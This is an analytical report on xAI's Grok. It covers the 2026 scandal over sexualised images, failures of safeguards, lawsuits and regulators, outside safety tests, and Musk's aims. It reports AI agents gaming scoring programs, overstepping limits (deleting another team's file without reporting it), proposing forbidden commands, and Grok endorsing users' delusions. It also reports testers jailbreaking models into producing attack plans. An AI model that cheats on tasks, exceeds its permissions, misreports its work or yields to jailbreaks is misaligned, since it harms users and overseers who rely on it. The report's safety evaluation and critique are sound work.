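The definition is also broad. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It counted images whether or not the person had consented, so Musk's own bikini picture would qualify. The images it counted as sexualised images of children may not all meet the legal definition of CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which presents CCDH's estimate as a minimum and its research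 category as a legal one.

CCDH is a critic of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. This history is a reason to compare CCDH's estimate with the one by Conger and colleagues. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised images of women. This estimate is lower than CCDH's partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days.

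The figure of 6,700 an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she analysed what Grok's account posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted the images that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour, 1.7 times as many.

CCDH's figure of 190 sexualised images a minute equals 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's 6,700. The gap probably has less to do with what each side called sexual than with how many images they started from. TechSpot reports Oh's estimate that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, compared with CCDH's 65 per cent. If 85 per cent was right for the day she studied, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in all, while the New York Times total averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh may have picked a quieter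 day, or her collection may have missed many posts.

| Analysis | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised men, women and children | 65%, or about 11,400 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | Images from 1 to 7 January, scaled to 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41%, or about 8,300 an hour |
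| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Posts by Grok's account | Suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | A stream of Grok's images | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute |

The AI Forensics figures in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* mostly describe the days before the surge, so Grok's output was already heavily sexualised when far fewer people were using it. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, gave a far lower estimate than the others. The estimate covers only the stream the company watched on the first day of the surge, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that Copyleaks called it conservative.

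All these counts cover only X and leave out Grok's app and website, where researchers cannot see what users make. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The public total may therefore omit the worst material.

### Why known-image matching missed them

If the first source's "basic filters" meant the usual check against a database of known CSAM, that check could have worked perfectly throughout the episode and still missed almost all of these images.

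The check depends on police or charity investigators first confirming that a picture shows child abuse. Software then converts the picture into a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image. Platforms keep only the codes. When a user uploads a file, the platform calculates its code and looks for a match. Many systems can still recognise a picture after someone has resized or slightly cropped it.

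An ordinary family photograph of a child has no match in a database of known abuse images, and neither does a sexualised version that Grok has just made from it. One of the Post's sources described this weakness at X, where an AI edit would not automatically set off the CSAM warnings. Adding the new picture to the database stops people from sharing it later, but by then Grok has already made and published it.

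Blocking new images requires a classifier or a limit on the feature itself, but developers risk prosecution if they test such safeguards against CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS that American law has no exception for researchers who make illegal images to find a model's weak points. This counts somewhat in xAI's favour, but the company could legally have tested whether Grok would undress a consenting adult employee in a photo. A block on undressing any real person would have protected children too.

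Matching does work against old material, but some lawsuits allege that xAI failed to stop even that. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* covers a class action alleging that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images. The Guardian's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* describes another case, in which the plaintiff's lawyers say that her images belong to a series that has circulated for about 20 years and is well known to the authorities. A database check should have had a good chance of catching pictures from that series, whether a user uploaded them or xAI collected them for training. Proof of either would suggest that xAI lacked even the basic filter that the first source credited it with, or had failed to apply it to these images. These are still allegations, and neither xAI nor SpaceX responded to The Guardian.

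### The safeguards Grok did have

Grok had written rules against this material. Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, an extract from Ars Technica, describes safety rules that xAI called "the highest priority", above any other instruction. But xAI also instructed Grok to assume good intent, and wrote in the system prompt that certain words suggesting youth did not necessarily mean a person was under age. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that this made the ban easier for the model to set aside. That is plausible, but he did not test it by running Grok with and without the line.

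According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok also usually refused to make fully nude images but agreed to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. That safeguard had some effect, since CCDH's total might otherwise have included far more nudity. But it was the wrong limit for this feature, because a stranger who alters a person's photograph to show them in a string bikini already does much of the harm that a nude image would.

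Salvaggio notes that X already marked some of Grok's images as NSFW after they were generated, so that users had to click before seeing them. Some software or setting was therefore identifying sexual images, and X published them anyway. Salvaggio points out that the company could have used the same detection to hold such images back. The detection would have made mistakes, and because X allows adult content, blocking everything marked NSFW would also have removed legal material. For edits of real people's photographs, though, wrongly blocking a few pictures would have been acceptable.

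Because of these measures, "zero safety" is not literally true of the image model. They also make the company's position worse in one respect, because it had some parts of a better safeguard and set them to allow the images through.

### The warnings before December

X's safety staff had warned managers of almost exactly this failure, so the episode seems to have been foreseeable. The Post's two sources for this do not say when the warnings began or which manager rejected them.

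One worker estimated from memory that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of "undress" requests from spring 2025. Someone who labels Grok's output may also see an unusual selection of requests, so the true rate could easily have been 70 per cent. But even a rate of 50 per cent would have meant that, more than six months before xAI gave the editing tool to everyone on X, the model had no effective block on undressing people.

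The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks its services created, including risks of this sort. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". That rating may have been more defensible if X wrote it before Grok could edit photographs. The omission of Grok is harder to defend, and Vergnolle argues that the law covers Grok either as part of X's service or as a related system. X could dispute her reading, and the European Commission has yet to rule on it.

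A reviewer of the December release could have tried the most obvious misuse in a few minutes on a colleague's photograph, with permission. Either nobody did, which would support the second source's claim about missing review, or somebody did and xAI released the feature anyway, which would mean that the company had a review but disregarded the result.

### Musk's defence

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, because it was meant to obey the law of each country or state, and that the company would immediately fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected.

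Musk's first statement contradicts CCDH's count less directly than it seems to, because he spoke only of naked images and only of what he knew. CCDH's count included images of children in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions. But Musk was responding to a narrower charge than the one his critics were making, and British law is not limited to naked images either. Ofcom (2026) states that it is illegal to possess an image of a child that is intimate or shows sexual activity, including one made by AI.

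Later cases have damaged the claim that Grok refuses anything illegal. In March 2026, three girls from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that someone had used Grok to turn their real photographs into CSAM. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI sued for turning three girls' real photos into AI CSAM*, another extract from Ars Technica, says that a tip led police to what may be the first confirmed CSAM from Grok. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina, accusing him of misusing Grok to make CSAM and explicit deepfakes, according to OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026). Although xAI can blame the user, its lawsuit depends on the claim that Grok produced illegal images.

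Hacking may well explain some cases. Pfefferkorn told PBS that users are very creative in getting round safeguards, even those of a company acting in good faith. But hacking cannot explain most of the 3 million images, because people asked for them openly in public threads and Grok complied. The fix was not immediate either, since two weeks passed between the start of the surge and the block on editing.

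xAI gave no real account of what had gone wrong. Several reports quoted an apology that referred to "a failure in safeguards", but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok had generated it at a user's request. A chatbot's apology is no evidence of what a company knows or plans to do. Knobloch attributes a similar phrase to X, which may be the same text under another name. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and was in a custody dispute with him, had a comparable experience. She told CBS that Grok had promised to stop making images of her and then made more. A reply in one conversation doesn't change the filters that apply to everyone else's requests.

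SpaceX's AI subsidiary, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence in court papers, gave a fuller answer in November 2026. It said that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent", that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and informs the police where appropriate. Punishing users may deter some of them, but the punishment comes after the image has been made.

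### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026, no regulator in Britain or the EU had reached a decision, and the main American cases were still unproven.

| Proceeding | Began | Main question | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | 12 January 2026 | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content? | Narrowed on 14 October; no findings yet |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | 3 February 2026 | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and with safeguards? | Investigation opened |
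| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Did X deal with the risks of adding Grok? | Undecided on 3 December |
| California's attorney general | January 2026 | Did xAI break state law on such images? | Letter of 16 January ordering xAI to stop |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Did the companies harm consumers by avoiding safeguards? | Lawsuits filed |
| Private class actions | From March 2026 | Is the company liable to the victims? | One case widened in July; more suits since |

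Ofcom has moved slowly, partly because of the law. It explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another. Its investigation therefore covers X, where xAI has tightened the rules most, but not the app. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, gave another reason in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said the regulator did not know what Grok had done until the investigation, because the feature "just appeared".

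Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X was open to users who had not proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom says the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so it is not a finding about Grok's image safeguards. If Ofcom finds against X on illegal content, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but X must first have a chance to reply.

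In the EU, a ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law when it had not yet enforced the existing law under which it was investigating X. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines acted much faster and banned Grok in January. However, a quick ban is a judgement about risk and reveals less about the company's conduct than a full investigation could.

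The American lawsuits contain the most direct accusations. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, quotes Virginia's claim that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for Grok. Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm for the Tennessee girls, alleges that xAI refused to adopt measures against CSAM that every other major AI company used. Virginia's claim requires evidence that xAI once had the safeguards and removed them, while the law firm's could be true even if xAI never built them. The Post's reporting that xAI rolled back its limits on sexual material gives Virginia's claim some support.

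### Too few people, or a decision?

The episode is weaker evidence about staffing than about safeguards. It fits the first source's account of a company that had lost its safety team, but a well-staffed team that managers ignored would have produced the same result. xAI also added a block to X within days once governments were threatening action, without having publicly replaced the people who had left, which suggests that it already had the necessary skill.

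The evidence on intent is mixed as well. Musk's post of 31 December shows that he knew Grok could put real people in bikinis, and that he thought it was funny. He consented to the use of his own picture, so the post doesn't show that he wanted strangers to do this to women and children. X then kept the feature open for another week before charging for it, which is more troubling because the abuse was obvious by that time. This could reflect indifference, a wish to keep the extra traffic, or slow decision-making in a company that was rushing to do many things at once.

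Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that for Musk's companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". To prove this, the state would need evidence of what managers knew and chose in December 2025. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can request X and xAI's messages about the launch, including any that record objections from safety staff or show who approved it.

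## How the Grok chatbot does in outside safety tests

The second source's charge of "zero safety" also covered the chatbot. Outsiders can check this without xAI's records by giving Grok dangerous requests, or tasks it could cheat on, and recording what it does. Tests in 2026 found working safeguards, so the claim is false if taken literally. But testers also found ways around those safeguards, sometimes with few resources, and Grok cheated far more often than most of its rivals.

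### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for safety and security problems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, cheat at ordinary work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Because training rewards a model for a good score, the model may learn to get the score without doing the job.

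*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counted three things as cheating: tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

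The test covered 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. The figures for Grok and the older Gemini model come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
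| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If each scenario had only one variant, each model made 125 runs. OpenAI's best model would then have cheated once and Grok about 64 times, a gap much too large to be luck. The order of the bottom two is less certain. If the runs were independent, Grok's true cheating rate could be from about 42 to 60 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 54 to 71. Repeats of the same scenario aren't fully independent, so the real ranges are probably wider.

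Google's results best show why a company's safety staffing shouldn't be inferred from a score like this. Google DeepMind has a large safety staff, yet one of its models cheated more than Grok, and nearly eight times as often as another Google model. A model's training clearly matters a great deal. SpaceXAI reported training Grok 4.7 with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, for longer and on harder tasks than its predecessor. That may have taught the model to cheat more, but showing this would require running the same test on both versions.

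Cheating is also common across the industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models cheating when it tested them on computer-security tasks. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating and warned that this method may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

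Instructions also affect how much models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall, though four models cheated more when told not to. A business that gives Grok firm instructions might therefore see much less cheating than Gray Swan did, but this isn't certain.

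Gray Swan has some conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models took the first four places. But Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can look for signs of unfair scoring.

Even a fair score would have limited bearing on the two former employees' claims, because SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 seven months after Field's article and neither man had complained about agents that cheat.

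### Dangerous requests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, ran covert tests much closer to the time of the former employees' claims. In spring 2026 its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a physical attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the requests set off safeguards on all four, such as refusing the request, removing information or suspending the account.

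However, GAO's staff bypassed the safeguards with common techniques and obtained feasible attack plans from every platform, each in less than 12 hours. GAO identified the platforms only as A to D in its results, so readers can't tell whether Grok's safeguards were easier to bypass than the others. The comparison would be weak anyway, because the staff did not ask every platform to plan the same kind of attack.

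In July, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared the models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way of making each model help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most forbidden requests) for either model below an estimated $14,000. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both cheap to break.

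The test concerned catastrophic misuse, so the result is hard to dismiss as a matter of tone or taste. It is compatible with the company's finding that Grok 4.5 refused nearly all dangerous biology requests, because a model can refuse almost everyone who asks directly and still comply after an attacker has tried hundreds of phrasings. Most users never make that effort, but the few who seriously want help with a weapon might.

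Grok did well in another biology test a few weeks later. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested whether models could refuse hazardous tasks disguised as normal research while still completing routine work. This is a better test than counting refusals, because a model that refused everything would fail the routine work. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested. Companies tend to publicise the tests they do well on, so xAI's announcement isn't a fair sample of Grok's results, but LatchBio ran the test and published its own analysis.

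The two organisations tested different versions of Grok. Grok 4.6 may have been safer than Grok 4.5, or it may just have been better at spotting a disguised request than at resisting a determined attacker.

Newer versions of Grok have not always scored better. On EuroSafeAI's index, which grades models out of 100 against principles drawn partly from European human rights law, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 66 and the newer Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent scored 60. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 67. Nearly all of Grok's decline came from one part of the index, where its score fell from 87 to 68. The two Grok models are different kinds of product, one built for speed and the other for several agents working together, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

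### A bare model and a finished product

A tester who connects to a model directly may see behaviour that users of the app never see, because the app adds a system prompt and filters. In an older test, from 2025, for example, SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, attacked Grok 4 without a system prompt. The model leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99 per cent of attempts.

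Basic protective instructions fixed most of the easy failures. After SplxAI repeatedly tested and improved the prompt, Grok passed 98 per cent of the firm's checks on staying within the intended business use. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* reported that the firm concluded Grok 4 was "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security prompting. SplxAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but xAI also found in its own tests of Grok 4 that the prompt made a large difference.

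A headline about the 99 per cent would have been accurate but misleading about the chatbot that the public uses. The figure would have mattered a lot to a business building its own product on Grok, because the business might not know that it had to supply the protection itself.

A good score is also limited evidence about a company's safety staff. If a few paragraphs of instructions can turn a very bad result into a good one, a company could pass such a test with one competent engineer and no safety team.

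XBOW, whose agents look for security holes in software, checks every command a model proposes before running it. Agents running on Grok 4.5 proposed forbidden commands at least as often as those running on several other models, but XBOW almost never had to shut them down. They usually accepted the block and tried another plan. XBOW has a commercial reason to emphasise how well its controls work, but it is still mildly reassuring that Grok usually changed course. A test that counted only the first forbidden command would have missed this.

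### Young users and people in distress

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, tested Grok in January 2026. Its staff used the app, the website and the @grok account on X, with test accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* concluded that Grok posed "unacceptable risks" for teenagers.

Some of the worst results concerned mental health. Testers posed as people who believed that others were watching them and that the government was tracking their thoughts. Grok agreed, added conspiracy theories of its own and never suggested they might need help. When testers said they were reluctant to talk to an adult about their mental health, Grok supported that reluctance. It also gave detailed advice that could worsen an eating disorder. Only the most explicit statements about self-harm got an appropriate reply, which suggests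 a safeguard that detected little beyond obvious wording.

xAI had put restrictions on accounts for under-18s. They could use only the standard chat, a story and a quiz mode for children, and one companion character, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, though, Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions, with sexually explicit content. In Kids Mode, on an account for a 14-year-old, Grok described a sexual assault as "regret sex". Teenagers could also avoid the restrictions altogether, because the app accepted whatever birth date they typed in and the website didn't check ages at all.

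The assessment counted some deliberate features against Grok, including erotic companions for adults. A larger safety team might not have removed those, since the company wanted them. Good Rudi's behaviour is better evidence of poor checking, because xAI had decided what this character should not do, and a single long test conversation might have revealed that it was breaking those rules.

Common Sense Media also found that the @grok account on X reinforced stereotypes more often and showed less empathy than the Grok app. Testing only the app therefore gives too favourable a picture of what Grok posts in public.

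These tests took place about a month before Field's article, around the time that the second source was complaining about the product. The results fit his complaint fairly well, allowing for exaggeration. But the assessment did not repeat the same conversations with rival chatbots, so it can't show whether Grok was unusually bad. It also judges Grok against eight principles rather than measuring how often it fails. Testers who look for dangerous replies will find some in any chatbot, and a parent would still want to know how often they occur.

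### From behaviour to the company

A low score, like the image scandal, could mean that xAI lacked safety staff or ignored them, but it could also mean that the safety team focused on a different danger. A high score is ambiguous too, because a company can buy filters from a supplier or copy a rival's methods. Test results would be better evidence about staffing if the same testers repeated the same test after every release. If a fault persisted through several versions after outsiders reported it, that would suggest that nobody at the company was responsible for fixing it, or that those responsible lacked the power to.

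The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies directly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Independent experts assessed nine companies in six areas. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. They gave xAI an F, along with the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Anthropic first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

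xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The change in rank makes the decline look steeper than it was. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, xAI had come fourth with only 1.17 points, and the company in last place had 0.98. A small slip could cost several places. But that last company had received a D minus, so unless the reviewers changed the boundaries, xAI's F means that its score fell as well as its rank.

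Between the two editions, xAI's safety leaders left, the image scandal broke and Field's article came out, so a lower grade is what we would expect if the first source's account is right. It is not independent proof of that account. Reviewers who had read about the departures may have marked xAI down because of them. An index like this also depends heavily on what companies publish, so a firm that did careful work in private would get little credit for it.

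All nine companies shared some failings. Krishan notes that none ran trials to measure how much its models help people cause real harm, and that none scored above C minus for its plans to keep very advanced AI under human control.

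## What Musk wanted from Grok, and his answer on safety teams

The second source said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because safety meant censorship to him, "in a sense". Outside tests show how Grok behaves, but not whether Musk wanted it to behave that way. In his public answer to the article, Musk dismissed separate safety teams as fake and did not mention the claim about his aims.

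### What "unhinged" could mean

At xAI, "unhinged" was the name of a Grok feature, a rude character that users could choose to talk to. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) reports that Musk first teased the mode in April 2024. By January 2025, a help page on xAI's website described its answers as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", and compared it to an amateur comedian still learning the job. Fortune listed it among Grok's features the following month.

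The word could also describe a model that refuses fewer requests for legal content, such as an erotic story about invented adults or a cruel joke about a politician. Or it could describe a model with weaker safeguards against serious harm, which would edit a photograph to undress a classmate or explain how to culture anthrax.

The second source said Musk wanted a "more unhinged" Grok while explaining why neither the image model nor the chatbot had any safety. In that context he evidently meant something worse than better insults, though the phrase alone could mean only that. Field doesn't quote Musk or give an example, so it is unclear how much worse.

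SpaceX's product names don't settle what the former employee meant by "unhinged". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's filing for investors, which refers to a "'Spicy' Imagine Mode" and an "'Unhinged' Voice Mode". Gizmodo explains that Spicy makes NSFW images and videos, while Unhinged gives the chatbot a combative personality. SpaceX's label for explicit pictures is therefore "Spicy", not "Unhinged", but a former employee talking to a reporter had no reason to stick to the product names.

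Musk could also have asked for an unhinged model wanting only more adult content, and got one that people could use to abuse strangers. If xAI removed the training examples that taught Grok to refuse sexual requests, the model might stop refusing those about real people as well as invented ones, unless someone added new examples that distinguished the two.

### Keeping people talking

Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds," in meeting after meeting. It measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

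A metric like this gives engineers a reason to weaken safeguards, even if nobody mentions them. Suppose a man asks Grok to play his girlfriend. He may leave after 20 seconds if it declines, but if it agrees and he stays for 20 minutes, the conversation scores sixty times as much. Engineers who want a better score will notice the difference, and the score doesn't measure harm.

xAI instructed Ani, its flirtatious companion, to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users, to be extremely jealous and to shout expletives when jealous. Another companion's instructions suggested asking a fun question or telling a random story whenever the conversation stalled. A chatbot doesn't need to be jealous to speak freely, so these instructions fit a plan to hold people's attention much better than a campaign against censorship.

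The waiver about explicit material is weaker evidence than it appears. It warned staff that they would encounter "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", but people who teach a model to refuse such content also have to look at it. xAI also sent the waiver weeks before Musk left government, so his full-time return can't have caused it, although he was already a visible presence at the company that spring.

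xAI originally told staff who labelled data to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. xAI later dropped that rule, accepting that Grok might. One person who worked with the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people. An employee on the audio team said they regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. Some of the labels may have taught Grok what to refuse, but the audio work was plainly meant to make Grok better at such conversations.

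Musk defended Grok's turn to sexual content as good business. Gold reported that he posted in August 2025 that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, presumably referring to the old idea that pornography helped sell video recorders. This commercial argument doesn't depend on any view about censorship.

Grok gained users during the scandal over undressed images. It rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps to the top ten, and its average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January 2026 were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December. Musk boasted about the rankings. The figures show that the company had no immediate commercial reason to regret the scandal, but they don't show that Musk planned it, or even that sexual images brought in most of the new users, since Grok was widely covered in the news and people may have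 downloaded it out of curiosity.

According to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025, and by December SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court. Only part of the $530 million relates to Grok's images, and many people subscribe for other reasons, so the two figures can't show whether the strategy was profitable.

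The Post reports that Musk pressed for more use of Grok and that xAI embraced sexual material as part of that push. No source in the article says he ordered staff to make Grok sexual. *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds's summary of the Post's findings for The Independent, says Musk told engineers to embrace sexual features. He may have done so, but the Post did not report it.

### What Musk asked for, and where he drew the line

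The closest thing to a record of Musk's instructions comes from Ashley St. Clair, who told the Post that Musk often showed her his messages to xAI engineers "saying make it more 'based,' whatever that means". "Based" is internet slang for someone who says what they think without caring who disapproves, often with right-wing connotations.

St. Clair has strong reasons to think badly of Musk. She is in a custody dispute with him and has sued xAI over sexualised and antisemitic images of her, including one that Dodds says came from a photograph taken when she was 14. But she described written messages that she saw herself, and a court could order xAI to produce them. If the messages exist, they confirm that Musk personally intervened in Grok's character. They don't show that he asked for weaker protection against abuse, because "based" might just mean blunt.

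One of Gold's sources said that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time. This is the best support for the second source's account of motive because it expresses almost the same idea, but it is independent only if Gold and Field talked to different people. Gold's source also described Musk's anger at the limits on Imagine but did not say which limits had annoyed him. They could have been limits on swimwear, violence or pictures of politicians.

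Musk publicly promised that Grok would obey the law everywhere. He said in January 2026 that its American NSFW settings would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as an R-rated film does. The word "imaginary" separates legal adult content from pictures of real people. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people. Kim's lawsuit also supports Musk, since it claims that he expected xAI to do proper safety testing.

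But Musk made these statements after the scandal had begun, and he was less careful as it spread. *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode, 2026), a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, describes how he got a picture of himself in a bikini. Another user had already had Grok add a bikini to a well-known photograph of Ben Affleck smoking. Musk asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with his own and called the result "perfect". Days later he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

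A rule that Grok must obey the law is also harder to build than it sounds. Grok would need to know where the user is, whether the person in a picture is real and whether that person has consented. The rule would also still allow some cruel pictures. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, makes it illegal to share explicit images of people without their consent, but a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini may not count as explicit.

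| Evidence | What it best supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinged Mode | A rude character | Users had to choose it |
| Messages asking for a more "based" Grok | A blunter character, perhaps with different politics | St. Clair is in dispute with Musk, and gives no dates |
| "User active seconds" | Longer conversations | Leaves open how staff were to achieve them |
| Companions' instructions | Emotional attachment and legal sexual content | No proof that Musk wrote or approved the wording |
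| New rules for labelling | Fewer limits on sexual content | Some labels may have taught Grok to refuse |
| Anger about limits on Imagine | Fewer limits on pictures | Unclear which limits |
| Statements about obeying the law | Legal content only | Made after the scandal began |
| Kim's lawsuit | Testing for serious harm | An allegation that also helps Kim's case |

The second source was very probably right that Musk wanted a ruder Grok with fewer limits, and xAI did offer sexual content under him. No public evidence shows that he wanted Grok to undress strangers or help with weapons. A more serious possibility is that he knew his demands made abuse likely and persisted anyway. Another of Gold's sources said that staff at X had consistently raised concerns about Grok's inappropriate content, including with Musk himself.

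New Mexico has made a similar allegation in court. On 1 December 2026 the state sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Naming Musk as a defendant could help the state's lawyers obtain his messages, which would be better evidence of what he wanted than former employees' memories. The claims in the 83-page complaint have not yet been proven.

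The second source was probably right about only part of Musk's motive. Musk's complaints about over-censoring fit that explanation, but the metric, the companions and the remark about VHS suggest he also wanted more users. He could easily have had both motives, since both would have led him to the same product. From the start, xAI sold Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, a slogan Rankin quotes from Virginia's lawsuit. That pitch appeals both to people who hate censorship and to people who are simply bored.

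### Is safety a form of censorship?

Many of Grok's users hold the belief that the second source attributed to Musk, so it deserves an answer whether or not he holds it. It starts from the fact that safeguards block some of what people ask for, including harmless requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that safeguards can also slow a model down and use more computing power. If a filter wrongly blocked one in 200 of 10 million requests a day (both figures are invented), people would have 50,000 harmless requests refused daily.

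The argument also depends on treating a refusal to write legal content as censorship, which it isn't in the strict sense. American free-speech law restrains the government, and a company that decides what its own product will write is acting more like a publisher. A user whom Grok refuses can still write the joke himself or try another chatbot.

A broader complaint does have force, though, when it comes to political speech. A few companies now supply chatbots to a large part of the public. If they all trained their models to avoid one side of the argument about immigration, many people would never read the best case for that side, and few would know anything was missing. Developers should have to justify refusals of this kind, and Musk was right to treat political slant in a chatbot as a problem.

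The case for allowing lawful adult content is weaker, but still fair. An adult who wants an erotic story about invented characters harms nobody, and X already allowed pornography. But this argument depends on the reader being an adult, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that teenagers could easily reach companions designed for erotic roleplay. Defending Grok's sexual content as a freedom for adults therefore requires at least one safeguard, a working age check.

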